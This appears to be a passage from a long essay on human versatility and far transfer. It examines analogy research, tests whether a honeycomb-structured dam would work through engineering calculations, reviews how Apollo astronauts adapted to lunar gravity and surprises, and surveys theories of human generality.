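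The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the process into three steps: retrieving a known case from memory, mapping it onto the new one, and evaluating the result. In the mapping, each element of one case should match only one in the other, and people prefer to match whole systems of connected relations, especially causal ones, over isolated similarities. Anything connected to the matched system in the old case but missing from the new one becomes a possible inference about the new case. For example, if the general's success depended on small groups arriving together, perhaps weak rays should arrive together too.

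The match needn't be perfect, and part of the skill is finding the right level of abstraction. Gick and Holyoak noticed that the mines in their story threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around them. The two problems still match at a more abstract level, because in both a full-strength attack along one path does unacceptable damage.

Gentner and Markman give the example of the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who wanted to explain why planets further from the sun move more slowly. He compared whatever moves the planets to sunlight, which weakens with distance. He couldn't have found this comparison by looking for objects that resemble planets.

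Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, note that people usually map a solution well once they have the earlier case in mind, but often fail to recall that case in a new context. The cases they do recall tend to resemble the new problem on the surface. Critics objected that memorising stories in a laboratory is too artificial to show this. In reply, according to the encyclopedia, Trench and Minervino used popular films that participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*, and had them argue a case by analogy. 70% used the film when the situation looked like the one in it, and 30% did when only the underlying relations matched.

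In Yudkowsky's example, the human mostly doesn't have to take this step. The hive and the dam are superficially similar because animals build both, and the human is looking at both. He is therefore like the students who were given a hint. A harder test would use an engineer who has a leaking dam and last saw a beehive as a child.

People may retrieve an analogy more easily if they have already tried to solve the problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005) gave people puzzles to attempt and later let them come across useful analogies without pointing them out. People solved more of their unfinished puzzles after seeing a relevant analogy than after unrelated tasks. Gick and Holyoak had found no advantage in working on the problem first. Of 20 students who had already worked on the tumour problem, 35% solved it after reading the story, about the same as students who read the story first. The two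 results are hard to reconcile with only one classic problem and one set of puzzles to go on, but the later one suggests that a builder already worried about a weak dam might learn more from seeing a hive.

### The distance from the hive to the dam

Researchers who disagree about far transfer often mean different things by "far". In 2002, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci proposed nine dimensions for describing it. Three concern what a person transfers: the type of skill, how the researcher measures the change in performance, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six compare the setting where the person learns something with the setting where they apply it. The table applies those six to the tumour problem and to a plausible version of the honeycomb dam.

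| Dimension | The general and the tumour | The hive and the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Field of knowledge | War to medicine | Insect nests to civil engineering |
| Physical setting | Usually the same room | Hive to riverbank |
| Time | Minutes | Possibly years |
| Purpose | Both parts of a study | Curiosity, then public works |
| Social setting | Much the same | Alone, then in a team |
| Form | Text to text | Something seen, then drawn and built |

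The classic experiment tests far transfer on only one of these dimensions. Barnett and Ceci's scheme therefore makes transfer to the honeycomb dam look even less likely than the low success rates suggest, since Catrambone and Holyoak eliminated unprompted transfer by changing little more than the time and the apparent purpose. But the scheme doesn't measure how much each kind of distance matters, and nobody can combine the dimensions into a single score.

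### Designers who borrow from nature

Experiments on how engineers deliberately take ideas from nature are closer to the case of the honeycomb dam than experiments that use stories about generals. David Jansson and Steven Smith showed in 1991 that designers copy too much from an example, which they called design fixation. In one task, they asked participants to design a spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece. Some participants also saw a sample design that broke this rule, and they were more likely than the others to include the banned features.

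Examples from biology may do less harm than examples of existing products. In a 2010 experiment by Jamal Wilson and colleagues, engineering students who saw a biological example produced more novel ideas than those who saw no example, and their ideas were just as varied. Seeing a human-made example reduced the variety. This is probably because students can't copy an animal part by part into a machine, so they have to think about what it does.

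T. W. Mak and L. H. Shu gave engineering students descriptions of biological processes and found that many of the students' ideas reused the organism or substance described rather than the way the process worked, which was the useful part. In 2009, Michael Helms, Swaroop Vattam and Ashok Goel reported similar mistakes among student teams they had watched in a university course on biologically inspired design. Teams settled on one animal early and stuck with it, or copied its solution without checking that the problem was the same.

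A honeycomb dam invites this mistake, because the hexagon is the most visible thing about a hive.

### Rare transfer, many skills

People are good at many domains even though they seldom carry ideas between them, partly because learning a new domain doesn't require much transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth pointed out that they had tested only how well people performed after training, not how fast they could improve. Practice at one task might not change performance on another but still make it quicker to learn. John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz revived this point in 1999, describing an exercise in which fifth-graders and college students planned how to save bald eagles. Both groups' plans were poor, but the college students asked much better questions about what they needed to find out, and would presumably have learned faster if given the chance.

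Weak far transfer fits the definition of domain generality as an ability to learn. A beekeeper who takes up dam building may start almost from nothing and still become competent, whereas a beaver does not become competent at beekeeping. The weaker far transfer is, the more impressive it is that one person can learn both crafts, because each has to be learned largely on its own. The experiments therefore count against the 2008 version of the argument, in which a human readily combines the two crafts, but barely weaken the 2011 version, in which a human learns both.

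Identical elements can also explain more transfer than the term suggests. Reading, counting and sketching to scale are elements of many crafts. Someone with these skills can learn from a dam-building manual, so a new domain shares more with the old ones than its materials suggest. But people mostly learn these skills from teachers, not by watching bees and beavers.

Another reply is that novices make poor test subjects. Michelene Chi and colleagues showed in 1981 that beginners in physics sort problems by the objects in them, such as ramps or pulleys, while experts sort them by the law that solves them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that people retrieve cases by their relations more easily as they gain expertise, perhaps because technical terms name those relations. An engineer who thinks of a dam as a weight that must not slide will recall different things from someone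 who thinks of it as a wall. However, expertise mostly helps within its own domain, so an expert on dams may still not think of bees.

Laboratory tests also count only one analogy as a success. A student who doesn't use the general's story may be using something else he knows. One participant in 1980 said his solution came from a company that repaired expensive light bulbs by aiming lasers at the broken filament from several angles, with each beam too weak to harm the glass. He had been thinking about it the night before. He could also explain how the general's story fitted, so it isn't clear which analogy came first. If people have dozens of usable analogies for a typical problem, a low success rate with one of them is weak evidence of how often they use any.

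Finally, a society doesn't need everyone to notice. Suppose each person who works on a problem has a 1% chance of spotting a useful analogy, independently of the others. In a group of 300, the chance that at least one of them does is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The other 299 can copy the result, which takes much less insight. People with the same schooling tend to miss the same things, so the true figure would be lower, but the principle holds. Bumblebees copy each other too, and comparative research would have to establish how far human copying goes beyond theirs. This reply, though, changes whose ability the example describes, from "a human" who combines the hive and the dam to one human in a hundred, plus everyone who learns from them.

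### How much the hexagon saves

The 2008 post and *General intelligence* both suggest strengthening a dam with honeycomb, so it is worth checking whether that would work.

Hexagonal cells need less wall than square or equilateral triangular cells of the same area. A regular hexagon with sides of length *s* has an area of 2.598*s*², so a hexagon with an area of 1 has sides of 0.620 and a perimeter of 3.722. Two cells share each wall, so each cell needs half of that, or 1.861. The table gives the same calculation for squares and equilateral triangles, the other two regular shapes that tile a plane.

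| Shape of a cell with an area of 1 | Perimeter | Wall needed per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 4.559 | 2.280 |
| Square | 4.000 | 2.000 |
| Hexagon | 3.722 | 1.861 |

Hexagons therefore need 7% less wall than squares. In 1999 the mathematician Thomas Hales proved that no other way of dividing a plane into equal areas uses less wall, even with irregular cells or curved walls. Curved walls made the proof hard because a cell that bulges outwards encloses more area for its perimeter, but pushes into its neighbour, which then encloses less.

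The 7% saving is valuable to bees, which use a lot of honey to make wax. It is worth little to a dam builder, because concrete is cheap by comparison and six-sided moulds cost more to make than four-sided ones.

The theorem is also about how much wall encloses a space, and has nothing to do with strength. Honeycomb is very stiff when something presses along the length of the cells, which is why aircraft makers put it between thin sheets in floor panels. It is much weaker when something presses from the side, because the walls bend at the corners. Lorna Gibson and Michael Ashby worked out standard formulas for this. For thin walls that fill a fraction ρ of the space, the sideways stiffness as a share of solid material is about 1.5ρ³ for hexagons and ρ/3 for triangles. With walls one-tenth as thick as they are long, hexagons fill about 11.5% of the space. Triangular cells made from the same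 amount of material would then be about 17 times stiffer:

$$\frac{\rho/3}{1.5\rho^3} = \frac{1}{4.5 \times 0.115^2} \approx 17.$$

A river pushes a dam sideways. If the builder stands the honeycomb's cells upright to fill them from above, the water presses across the cells, the direction in which honeycomb is weak.

### What ten metres of water requires

A dam like this has to hold still. Water pressure grows with depth, from zero at the surface to about 98 kN per square metre (kilonewtons, the unit of force) at 10 m. The average is half that, and it acts over 10 square metres for every metre of the dam's length, so the total push is

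$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 9.81 \times 10^2 \approx 490 \text{ kN per metre of length}.$$

Friction with the ground resists it. If the friction coefficient is 0.7 and the builder wants a safety factor of 1.5, the dam must weigh at least

$$\frac{1.5 \times 490}{0.7} \approx 1{,}050 \text{ kN per metre of length}.$$

Concrete weighs 24 kN per cubic metre, so a solid dam needs a cross-section of about 44 square metres. If the section is a triangle 10 m high with a vertical face towards the water, its base is 8.8 m wide. The dam is in no danger of tipping over, because the turning effect of its weight, which holds it down, is almost four times that of the water.

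The concrete inside the dam is under little stress. Spread over the base, 1,050 kN is about 0.12 newtons per square millimetre, while ordinary concrete can bear 20 or more. Reinforcing the inside "for extra strength" is therefore unnecessary. The dam needs weight, which a honeycomb structure reduces.

The table shows what happens if the builder divides the dam into cells that take up half its volume. Empty cells save no concrete, because the dam weighs half as much for its size and so has to be twice as big. Filling the cells with gravel, which weighs 18 kN per cubic metre, does save concrete, because gravel is a cheap source of weight. The last two columns also account for water seeping under the dam and lifting it, which the simple version ignores. They assume a triangular section with full water pressure under the upstream edge, falling steadily to zero at the downstream edge.

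| Design | Outline (m²) | Concrete (m²) | Outline with uplift (m²) | Concrete with uplift (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid concrete | 44 | 44 | 74 | 74 |
| Half concrete, half empty cells | 88 | 44 | 480 | 240 |
| Half concrete, half gravel | 50 | 25 | 94 | 47 |

Uplift makes the empty honeycomb, which was already pointless, much worse. A dam 10 m high would have to be 96 m wide because it would be almost light enough to float. The gravel version still saves more than a third of the concrete. Real dams have drains that relieve much of the uplift, so the true figures lie somewhere between the two pairs of columns.

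A faithful copy of the hive would leave the cells empty until there was something to store in them. The useful dam design keeps the thin walls around a large volume but fills the cells with rubble, which would make a comb useless to bees.

### Real dams with cells

Engineers do build dams out of gravel-filled cells. To keep a stretch of river dry during construction, they often drive interlocking steel sheets into the riverbed to form a row of large cells, and fill these with sand or gravel. They call this structure a cellular cofferdam. The cells are usually round because the fill pushes outwards, and a round wall resists this by stretching evenly, while the flat sides of a hexagon would bulge.

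One type does contain the bees' angle. It has two rows of curved outer walls, with straight cross walls connecting them. Engineers usually make two outer curves and a cross wall meet at 120° because three equal pulls balance at that angle. Three honeycomb cells also meet at 120°, but there the angle comes from bees sharing out space. An engineer who started from the balance of forces would reach the same angle without having seen a hive.

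Hollow concrete dams solve the problem of weight in another way. Nils Ambursen, a Norwegian-born engineer, patented a design in 1903 in which a sloping concrete slab rests on a row of upright supports with open space between them. Water pressing down on the slab helps hold the dam in place. If the face leans at 45°, the water above it weighs 490 kN per metre of length, nearly half of the 1,050 required, so the dam needs to weigh only 560 kN. A triangle 10 m high and 10 m wide that is half empty weighs 600 kN, so 25 square metres of concrete are enough, the same as in the gravel version but without the gravel. The open space also lets seepage drain away, which reduces the uplift. The main dam at Itaipu, on the border between Brazil and Paraguay, is a hollow concrete dam nearly 200 m high. Hollow dams take more labour and more complicated moulds, which is a large part of why engineers often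 choose solid ones.

The closest thing to Yudkowsky's picture is probably the geocell, which the US Army Corps of Engineers helped to develop in the 1970s. It is a sheet of joined plastic strips that opens into a honeycomb-like shape, and workers fill it with soil or gravel. The cells stop the fill from spreading sideways under a load. Engineers use geocells to support roads over soft ground and to protect slopes and channels from erosion. Joined strips form this shape when pulled apart, so the hive may not have inspired the invention.

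Novick and Holyoak (1991) distinguish mapping an old problem onto a new one from adapting its solution, and the dam shows how much work adapting can take. Matching a wall in the hive to a wall in the dam is quick. Adapting the solution means discarding the hexagon, keeping the thin shared walls, adding gravel or a sloping face, and knowing about friction and uplift, which neither the bee nor the beaver can demonstrate. Yudkowsky's engineer of 2013 might manage this, but the onlooker of 2008, who thinks "Oh, I see how to do it", would most likely build the dam with the empty cells.

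## The record of people working on the Moon

Twelve people have worked on the Moon, all on American missions between July 1969 and December 1972. They went outside in pairs 14 times, for a total of about 82 hours, going by the times listed in *The Apollo Number* (Carr and McGee, 2009). The Apollo missions provide the best record of what people do in a place that natural selection never prepared them for. The record is unusually detailed because NASA filmed much of the work, recorded the astronauts' conversations with Mission Control in Houston, and tracked their heart rates.

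### When walking turns into running

A short calculation predicts how weak gravity should change the way people walk. A walker's hips swing over each straight leg in an arc, like an upside-down pendulum. Something has to pull the body towards the foot to keep it on the arc, and in the simplest model gravity does this. For a person of mass *m*, speed *v* and leg length *L*, the pull needed is *mv*²/*L*, and gravity supplies *mg*. Biologists call the ratio of the two the Froude number, after William Froude, who used it to compare ships of different sizes:

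$$\text{Froude number} = \frac{mv^2/L}{mg} = \frac{v^2}{gL}$$

Above 1, gravity is too weak to keep the walker's feet on the ground. On Earth, people switch to running well before that, at about 0.5. Gravity is 9.81 m/s² on Earth and 1.62 m/s² on the Moon, so for someone with legs 0.9 m long the switch should come at

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 9.81 \times 0.9} \approx 2.1 \text{ m/s on Earth}, \qquad \sqrt{0.5 \times 1.62 \times 0.9} \approx 0.85 \text{ m/s on the Moon}.$$

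An astronaut on the Moon should therefore start to run at the speed of a slow stroll. On Earth, only someone with legs 15 cm long would have to switch from walking to running at that speed, so the astronauts had not experienced this even as toddlers.

Kram, Domingo and Ferris (1997), in *Effect of Reduced Gravity on the Preferred Walk–Run Transition Speed*, tested the rule on nine volunteers. Each walked on a treadmill while stretched rubber springs supported part of their weight by pulling up on a bicycle saddle beneath them. The researchers raised the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s and asked the volunteers whether they would rather walk or run. On average, the volunteers switched from walking to running at 1.98 m/s at full weight and at 0.97 m/s at a tenth of their weight. The Froude number at the switch stayed close to 0.5 until gravity fell below about 0.4 of its normal strength. It then rose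 to 1.1 at a tenth of normal gravity, a value at which walking is impossible under the simple model.

Kram and colleagues suspected that swinging the arms and legs presses the body down. They estimated that at a fifth of normal gravity, this extra force peaked at 0.16 of normal gravity. Adding it brings the total to 0.36 and the Froude number back to about 0.44. The harness may have exaggerated the effect, because it held up the trunk but left the limbs at their full weight. An aircraft flying in arcs avoids this problem by making everything on board lighter for about 30 seconds at a time. According to Carr and McGee, eight people tested this way switched from walking to running at an even higher Froude number, so the harness can't be the whole explanation.

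The astronauts differed from the volunteers in the opposite direction. Carr and McGee found 38 occasions in the Apollo films and transcripts where they could identify both an astronaut's gait and his speed. The table gives their estimate and the others as speeds for a leg of 0.9 m.

| Condition | Froude number at the switch | Speed at the switch (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule, on Earth | 0.5 | 2.10 |
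| Usual rule, on the Moon | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Lunar gravity in a harness (interpolated) | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| Lunar gravity in an aircraft | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| Apollo astronauts in spacesuits | 0.36 | 0.72 |

Carr and McGee attribute much of the difference to the suit. On the Moon, a suit with its backpack weighed at most 156 newtons, and the air pressure in one leg pushed upwards with nearly three times that force, so the suit could hold itself up. Only the astronaut's body weight kept him on the ground, but he had to move the mass of both his body and the suit. They calculate that this explains about 60% of the gap between the astronauts and the harness result.

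Nine of the 38 occasions come from a single three-minute trial by Buzz Aldrin. Without them, the astronauts' Froude number rises to 0.48, which corresponds to 0.83 m/s and is almost exactly what the usual rule predicts. The match is probably a coincidence, because low gravity seems to raise the threshold and the suit seems to lower it. The estimate also depends on counting the astronauts' lope as walking, although Kram and colleagues define running as a gait in which both feet leave the ground, as they do in a lope.

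### Learning to move

*Lunar Gaits* (Jones, 1995) describes four ways the astronauts moved around on the Moon. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin mostly walked flat-footed on the first landing. Most of the later astronauts loped, pushing off with each step and floating forward before landing on the other foot. Ed Mitchell and Gene Cernan preferred to skip with the same foot always in front. The two-footed kangaroo hop was useful only for coming down a steep hill.

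Astronauts seem to have chosen their gait largely by personal preference. On Apollo 16 one man generally walked and the other, Charlie Duke, hopped. Kubis, Elrod and colleagues (1972), in *Apollo 16 Time and Motion Study*, found that when the two covered the same stretch in the same time, they used energy at similar rates, about 326 watts for the walker and 347 for Duke. Duke changed to a fast walk when he had to carry two bulky packages of instruments uphill.

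Armstrong said afterwards that adapting to lunar gravity "was not difficult" and didn't need exhaustive training. But some habits from Earth didn't work on the Moon. A man in a suit weighs little there but has as much momentum as he would on Earth at the same speed, so Aldrin needed two or three steps to stop from a fast pace. He also had to watch the ground four or five steps ahead, instead of the one or two that would be enough on Earth. Armstrong nearly fell over backwards after a high jump. Duke tried a high jump on Apollo 16 and landed on the backpack that supplied his air. He later wrote that he had thought he was about to die.

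Most of the improvement came within two working days. Researchers in Houston compared how fast the Apollo 15 astronauts moved around their work sites under similar conditions. According to Jones, their speeds rose from 0.3 to 0.46 m/s during the first excursion and to 0.61 m/s during the second, and didn't rise further during the third. The first two excursions together lasted less than 14 hours.

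Surviving film shows the astronauts taking short steps with their feet well apart. Kubis, Elrod and colleagues (1972) noted in *Apollo 15 Time and Motion Study* that the suit forced the men to walk with their feet 25 to 38 cm apart. Fear of falling, which makes people on Earth walk this way, may therefore have had little to do with the astronauts' gait.

Moving about on the Moon may not have taken much intelligence. In *Comparative Measurements of Man's Walking and Running Gaits*, a report published three years before the first crewed landing, volunteers in a NASA simulator said that a lope felt the most natural. *Effects of simulated hypo-gravity on lower limb kinematic and electromyographic variables* (2023) mentions an experiment in which people at simulated lunar gravity began bounding or skipping at 1.1 m/s without deciding to. If people adopt a suitable gait automatically, the astronauts'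 success in walking is no more evidence of general intelligence than the comb that honeybees built in orbit.

The gait is partly learned, however. *Human Locomotion in Hypogravity* (Lacquaniti, Ivanenko and colleagues, 2017) reports that when a harness takes part of the weight off toddlers who have just learned to walk, they lift their feet too high and swing them too far forward, whereas older children and adults barely change how they move. Children also need several months of walking before they save energy as adults do. So the astronauts were partly using a skill they had learned as children under full gravity, and walking on the Moon was mostly near transfer.

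### Slower work

The astronauts also had to set up instruments, collect rocks and, on the last three missions, unload and drive a rover. They had rehearsed these jobs in suits on Earth, so Kubis and colleagues could compare the times. Thirteen tasks on Apollo 16 took 83 minutes in the last rehearsal and 145 minutes on the Moon, 74% longer. Planting the flag took 3.3 minutes in rehearsal and 7.1 on the Moon.

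Exhaustion doesn't explain why the men worked more slowly on the Moon than in rehearsal, because they used energy about 90% faster in rehearsal. The suit alone doesn't explain it either, because they wore it in both places. Kubis and colleagues found in their earlier report on Apollo 15 that fine work with the hands suffered more than large movements. The conditions seem to have mattered more than the person, since the commanders of Apollo 15 and Apollo 16 each took 5.9 minutes to set up the rover, although one had been quicker than the other in his last rehearsal. Caution may also have slowed the men down, because a torn glove could have killed them on the Moon but not in Florida.

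These men worked at a little over half their practised speed but still more than well enough to be useful, the standard that seemed fair for chess. They also got better with practice. On Apollo 15, a task took about 10% less energy on the second excursion than on the first.

### The hidden rim of Cone crater

In February 1971, Alan Shepard and Ed Mitchell of Apollo 14 set out to look into Cone crater, which is 330 m across and about 1.5 km from where they had landed, but they never saw it. Photographs from a later spacecraft show that they came within 40 m of the rim, according to *Apollo 14 Hike To Cone Crater* from NASA's Scientific Visualization Studio.

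Part of the problem was judging distance. On Earth, far-off hills look hazy, and trees or buildings usually give a sense of scale. The Moon has no air to cause haze, and a boulder there could be almost any size. Jones (1995), in *Geology at Cone Crater*, reproduces what the two men said as they walked towards a white boulder near the rim. Mitchell guessed that it was 50 yards (45 m) away, then remarked, "It's further than it looked." Shepard replied that this was "the order of the day". The true distance was about 60 m, so Mitchell's guess was a quarter too low, which Jones considers reasonably good.

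The shape of the ground misled them more seriously. They had climbed towards a ridge that Shepard took for the rim, a mistake Aviation Week's *From The Archives* attributes to a slight dip in the terrain. They were approaching the crater's southern edge, which isn't raised, and the northern edge is about 40 m lower, so no raised rim showed them where the crater was. Hikers on Earth often make a similar mistake when they take a false summit for the top of a mountain. Cone crater is therefore weaker evidence that inherited abilities fail on the Moon than it first appears, though Mitchell's remark suggests that he did have some trouble judging distance there.

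The failure did little harm, because the men were close enough to collect some of the rocks geologists wanted, which the impact had thrown up from deep underground. On the next three missions the astronauts drove a rover with a navigation system that displayed the distance and direction back to the lander. The engineers didn't have to improve the astronauts' ability to judge distance, because they could provide an instrument to measure it.

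### Repairs with tape

The best-known improvisation of the Apollo programme took place in flight. In April 1970 an oxygen tank exploded while Apollo 13 was on its way to the Moon, and its three astronauts had to live for about four days in a lander designed to support two people for two days. The lander's carbon dioxide filters were running out. The main spacecraft had plenty of spares, but they were square and the lander's sockets were round. Engineers in Houston worked out how to connect the spares using plastic bags, cardboard and a suit hose, and Mission Control read the instructions to the crew. The joints depended on duct tape, which Hackaday's *Lunar Auto Repair Depends On The Sticky Stuff* (2009) calls the common ingredient in repairs of this kind.

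The Apollo 17 crew made their repair on the lunar surface in December 1972. According to the Apollo Lunar Surface Journal, NASA's annotated transcript of the missions, Cernan caught a hammer on one of the rover's rear fenders and tore part of it off. He taped it back on, but the tape came loose about four hours later. Without the fender, the wheel threw dust over everything, and lunar dust is abrasive and clings to equipment.

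While the crew slept, five men in Houston designed a replacement fender using only things the astronauts had with them. Google Arts & Culture's *Duct Tape Auto Repair on the Moon* lists the parts as four of the mission's 28 maps, tape, and two clamps from a telescope. Cernan and Harrison Schmitt taped the maps together inside the lander, away from the dust, and the new fender held. Two of the five designers, John Young and Duke, had driven a rover on the Moon eight months earlier and lost part of a fender themselves.

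These episodes are closer to the honeycomb dam than anything else in the record. Karl Duncker, who devised the tumour problem, also showed that people find it hard to see a new use for a familiar object. To use a map as a fender, someone has to think of it as a stiff sheet of a certain size. But the designers knew exactly what the problem was and had a complete list of the materials, which narrowed the search much as a hint did for Gick and Holyoak's students. They could also build and test their solution on Earth first. Cernan made his own first attempt on the spot, with dust on everything, and it lasted an afternoon. That attempt most resembles one person working alone on an unfamiliar problem.

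### Training and staff

NASA left as little as it could to improvisation. Before Apollo 11, Armstrong and Aldrin each spent several hundred hours in simulators of their two spacecraft. They also practised moving in simulated lunar gravity, both in an aircraft and in a suspension rig nicknamed the POGO. Aldrin complained that the aircraft's floor gave much better grip than the Moon, and that the POGO had made him expect to push off with his toes more than he did there.

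Landing needed much more practice than walking. The commanders trained on a machine that looked like a flying bedstead. A jet engine held up five-sixths of its weight, and the pilot controlled the rest with rockets, so it handled roughly as a lander would above the Moon. NASA and its contractors built five of these machines, including early test versions, and three of them crashed. All three pilots ejected safely, including Armstrong in May 1968. Fourteen months later, he had to steer past a crater the size of a football field to find a safe place to land on the Moon. No one had rehearsed that approach, but he had spent a long time learning how such a craft responds.

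People on Earth kept supporting the astronauts on the surface. During 22 minutes near Cone crater, Fred Haise in Houston told Shepard and Mitchell to skip one experiment, asked for their oxygen readings, warned them how long they had left, and changed their next destination. NASA estimates that the programme employed about 400,000 people at its peak, or about 33,000 for each man who walked on the Moon. Most of these employees worked at some 20,000 companies and universities.

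The astronauts' preparation went mainly to the parts of the job that least resembled life on Earth. The twelve men who walked on the Moon learned to do so within hours, with modest preparation. Flying the lander took years of simulator training, on top of long careers, mostly as military or test pilots. Schmitt, a professional geologist, was the exception. Jones notes that Schmitt could chip samples off boulders more easily than Cernan could, so at least his skill with a hammer transferred to the Moon with little trouble.

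### Crewed flights since Apollo

Nobody has stood on the Moon since Cernan and Schmitt left. In April 2026, four astronauts flew around it and back to Earth on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. They didn't land, so the flight added nothing to what we know about walking or working there. Under the plan NASA announced in February 2026, the next crew will practise docking with a lander in Earth orbit in 2027, and the first landing will follow in 2028 at the earliest.

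The longest Apollo stay lasted three days, and Lacquaniti and colleagues point out that researchers know much less about living in weak gravity for a long time than about weightlessness. Longer stays during the new landings could show whether the Apollo 15 astronauts stopped improving after two excursions because they had reached their own limits or only those of their suits.

### The air they took with them

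Bostrom and Yudkowsky's Moon example rests on the vacuum. An obvious objection is that the astronauts never encountered it, because a suit or a cabin wall always separated them from it. They breathed oxygen at a comfortable temperature and followed instructions in English. On the later missions a fully loaded suit had a mass of 96 kg, more than the man inside it, and each excursion used roughly 3 to 5 kg of supplies an hour. On this view, people brought a small part of Earth's environment with them instead of adapting to the Moon, and the remaining differences, such as the gravity and the misleading distances, were mild enough for ordinary human abilities to handle.

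The objection is right about the astronauts. A dog in a well-made suit would also survive on the Moon.

But engineers had to design the suit, which meant working out how a joint bends when the air inside it pushes it straight, how to remove an astronaut's body heat where there is no air to carry it away, and what sunlight does to fabric without an atmosphere to filter it. None of these problems existed in the ancestral environment. The reply therefore preserves the argument but applies it mainly to the people who worked on these problems in Houston and in factories across the United States, most of whom never left the Earth.

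People have made submarines, diving bells, heated huts in Antarctica and pressurised aircraft, each to keep out a different danger. Beavers also protect themselves by damming a dangerous stream to make a safe pond, but they always make the same kind of pond.

The engineers also knew more about vacuum than the argument implies. Scientists had experimented with air pumps since the seventeenth century, and pilots had worn pressure suits since the 1930s. The company that made the Apollo suits was better known for its bras and girdles, and its seamstresses already knew how to sew close-fitting garments from several materials. People reached the Moon by many short steps from things they already understood. That is still impressive, since no other species has taken even the first few of those steps. But it is better evidence that people can learn new domains gradually, with teachers and rehearsals,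 than that they can cope with them on arrival.

The Apollo missions are strong evidence that people can work in domains that evolution never prepared them for. They are much weaker evidence that people can work in domains they haven't trained for, because NASA tried to have the astronauts rehearse everything. The exceptions were surprises, such as the square filters, the broken fender and the crater that Armstrong had to avoid, and experts were available to help with all but the last.

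### From an organisation to a mind

The Moon landings prove that people can reach the Moon, but they show little about how likely that success was. The Soviet Union also tried to send people there, with engineers who had much the same training, but its giant rocket failed on all four launches. Early in the Apollo programme, a fire killed three astronauts on the ground. If human generality were enough to reach the Moon, both countries should have succeeded, so money, organisation and luck evidently mattered as well.

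Inferring what a group's members can do from what the group achieves is also risky. No one at NASA understood every part of the rocket, the suits and the computers. Crediting each of the 400,000 people who worked on Apollo with the ability to reach the Moon would be the same mistake as crediting each bee in a colony with a knowledge of geometry. One programme by one species is also not enough evidence to determine how much of the achievement is due to individual intellect and how much to inherited culture.

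The twelve astronauts are a poor sample of humanity because NASA chose them for their health, education and calm in an emergency. Only the evidence about walking clearly applies to other people, because the volunteers in the harness experiments weren't astronauts and changed their gait just as readily.

The individual careers are better evidence of domain generality than the landing, because they would show it even if the mission had failed. A bee that builds comb can't move to a colony that does something else, since all honeybee colonies build comb. Apollo depended on people who changed jobs. Women who had sewn girdles learned to sew pressure suits, and test pilots learned enough geology to choose which rocks to bring home. With a good deal of teaching, each became useful in a new domain within a few years.

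## Comparative and cultural studies of what makes humans versatile

Researchers explain people's ability to change trades in three main ways. Some think humans have a central capacity that helps with every kind of task. Others think humans have many evolved specialisms, as other animals do, but can combine them. A third group credits cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve until no one could have invented it alone. On this view, a person without other people's knowledge would not be much more versatile than an ape.

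### Smiths, captains and spearmen

*General intelligence* presents Yudkowsky's case for a central capacity, which begins with an ancient Greek who knows nothing about the brain. To him, a ship's captain and a smith do completely different work. Knowing about ships doesn't help with anvils, and a man who can fight with a spear still has to learn to use a sword. Yet humans are better than chimpanzees at all of these things. Evolution can't have given humans a separate instinct for each, because for most of human history there were no ships or anvils. The tasks must therefore share hidden subproblems that humans are better at solving.

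According to the entry, sailing, smithing and fighting all involve building long plans out of familiar chunks and correcting movements while making them. The cerebral cortex may do the planning, and the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, may do the correcting. An ape with a better cortex and cerebellum would then improve at all three jobs at once. The entry presents this only as a "straw illustration" of a much more complicated story.

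The reasoning is good, since a few shared causes are more plausible than a long run of coincidences, but it doesn't show what those causes are. The most obvious subproblem that a smith's and a captain's jobs share is learning from someone who already knows how to do the work, which the cultural explanation emphasises.

*General intelligence* also argues that learning about the cortex showed people that different tasks have more in common than they had thought. If further discoveries will probably change their opinions in the same direction, they should partly change them now. However, discoveries about the brain have supported both generality and specialisation. Neurologists have also described patients who can't recognise faces but can still recognise most objects, which looks more like a specialised ability. The entry acknowledges that programs learned to play Go better than any human without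 general intelligence, contrary to some serious predictions.

### Specialisms that combine

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped to found evolutionary psychology, start from the fact that methods built for one problem usually work better than methods meant for all problems. They distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a particular recurring problem, from improvisational intelligence, which copes with new ones. They think improvisational intelligence grew out of dedicated intelligence, as natural selection bundled many dedicated systems together and added ways to use facts that are true only here and now, such as that a path is flooded, without mistaking them for permanent truths. A few dedicated systems could handle a wide range of problems, since ten of them can work alone or together in 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 combinations.

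The archaeologist Steven Mithen made a similar argument in *The Prehistory of the Mind* (1996). He proposed that Neanderthals had separate intelligences for animals, tools and social life, and rarely combined them. They knew their prey well and made excellent stone tools, but according to Mithen they didn't carve bone or design weapons for particular animals. He thought modern humans could combine these kinds of knowledge, an ability he called cognitive fluidity. The honeycomb dam would be a good example, since it applies knowledge of an animal to a building problem. Archaeologists have since found Neanderthal bone tools for working hides, about 50,000 years old, so the contrast is less sharp than Mithen thought.

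Elizabeth Spelke, a developmental psychologist, proposed that language lets people combine information from separate systems in the brain. Even if one system deals with colour and another with place, a sentence can join words for both. Steven Pinker developed John Tooby and Irven DeVore's idea of the "cognitive niche", in which practical knowledge, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more useful. He added that people use metaphor to extend old abilities to new subjects, as when they say that prices rise or that an argument has force.

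This explanation partly agrees with Yudkowsky's, which also allows for several factors that together make up the central capacity. The main question is whether each factor works on any subject matter. A system that builds plans out of chunks would help with both ships and anvils, whereas an inherited feel for animal behaviour would help mainly with animals, at least until something connected it to the other factors.

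### Kayaks, manioc and starving explorers

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have done the most to develop the cultural explanation. They agree that intelligence matters but argue that it isn't enough to explain human versatility. A kayak is hard to understand fully even with modern science, yet small communities without laboratories developed it by copying what worked and occasionally improving it.

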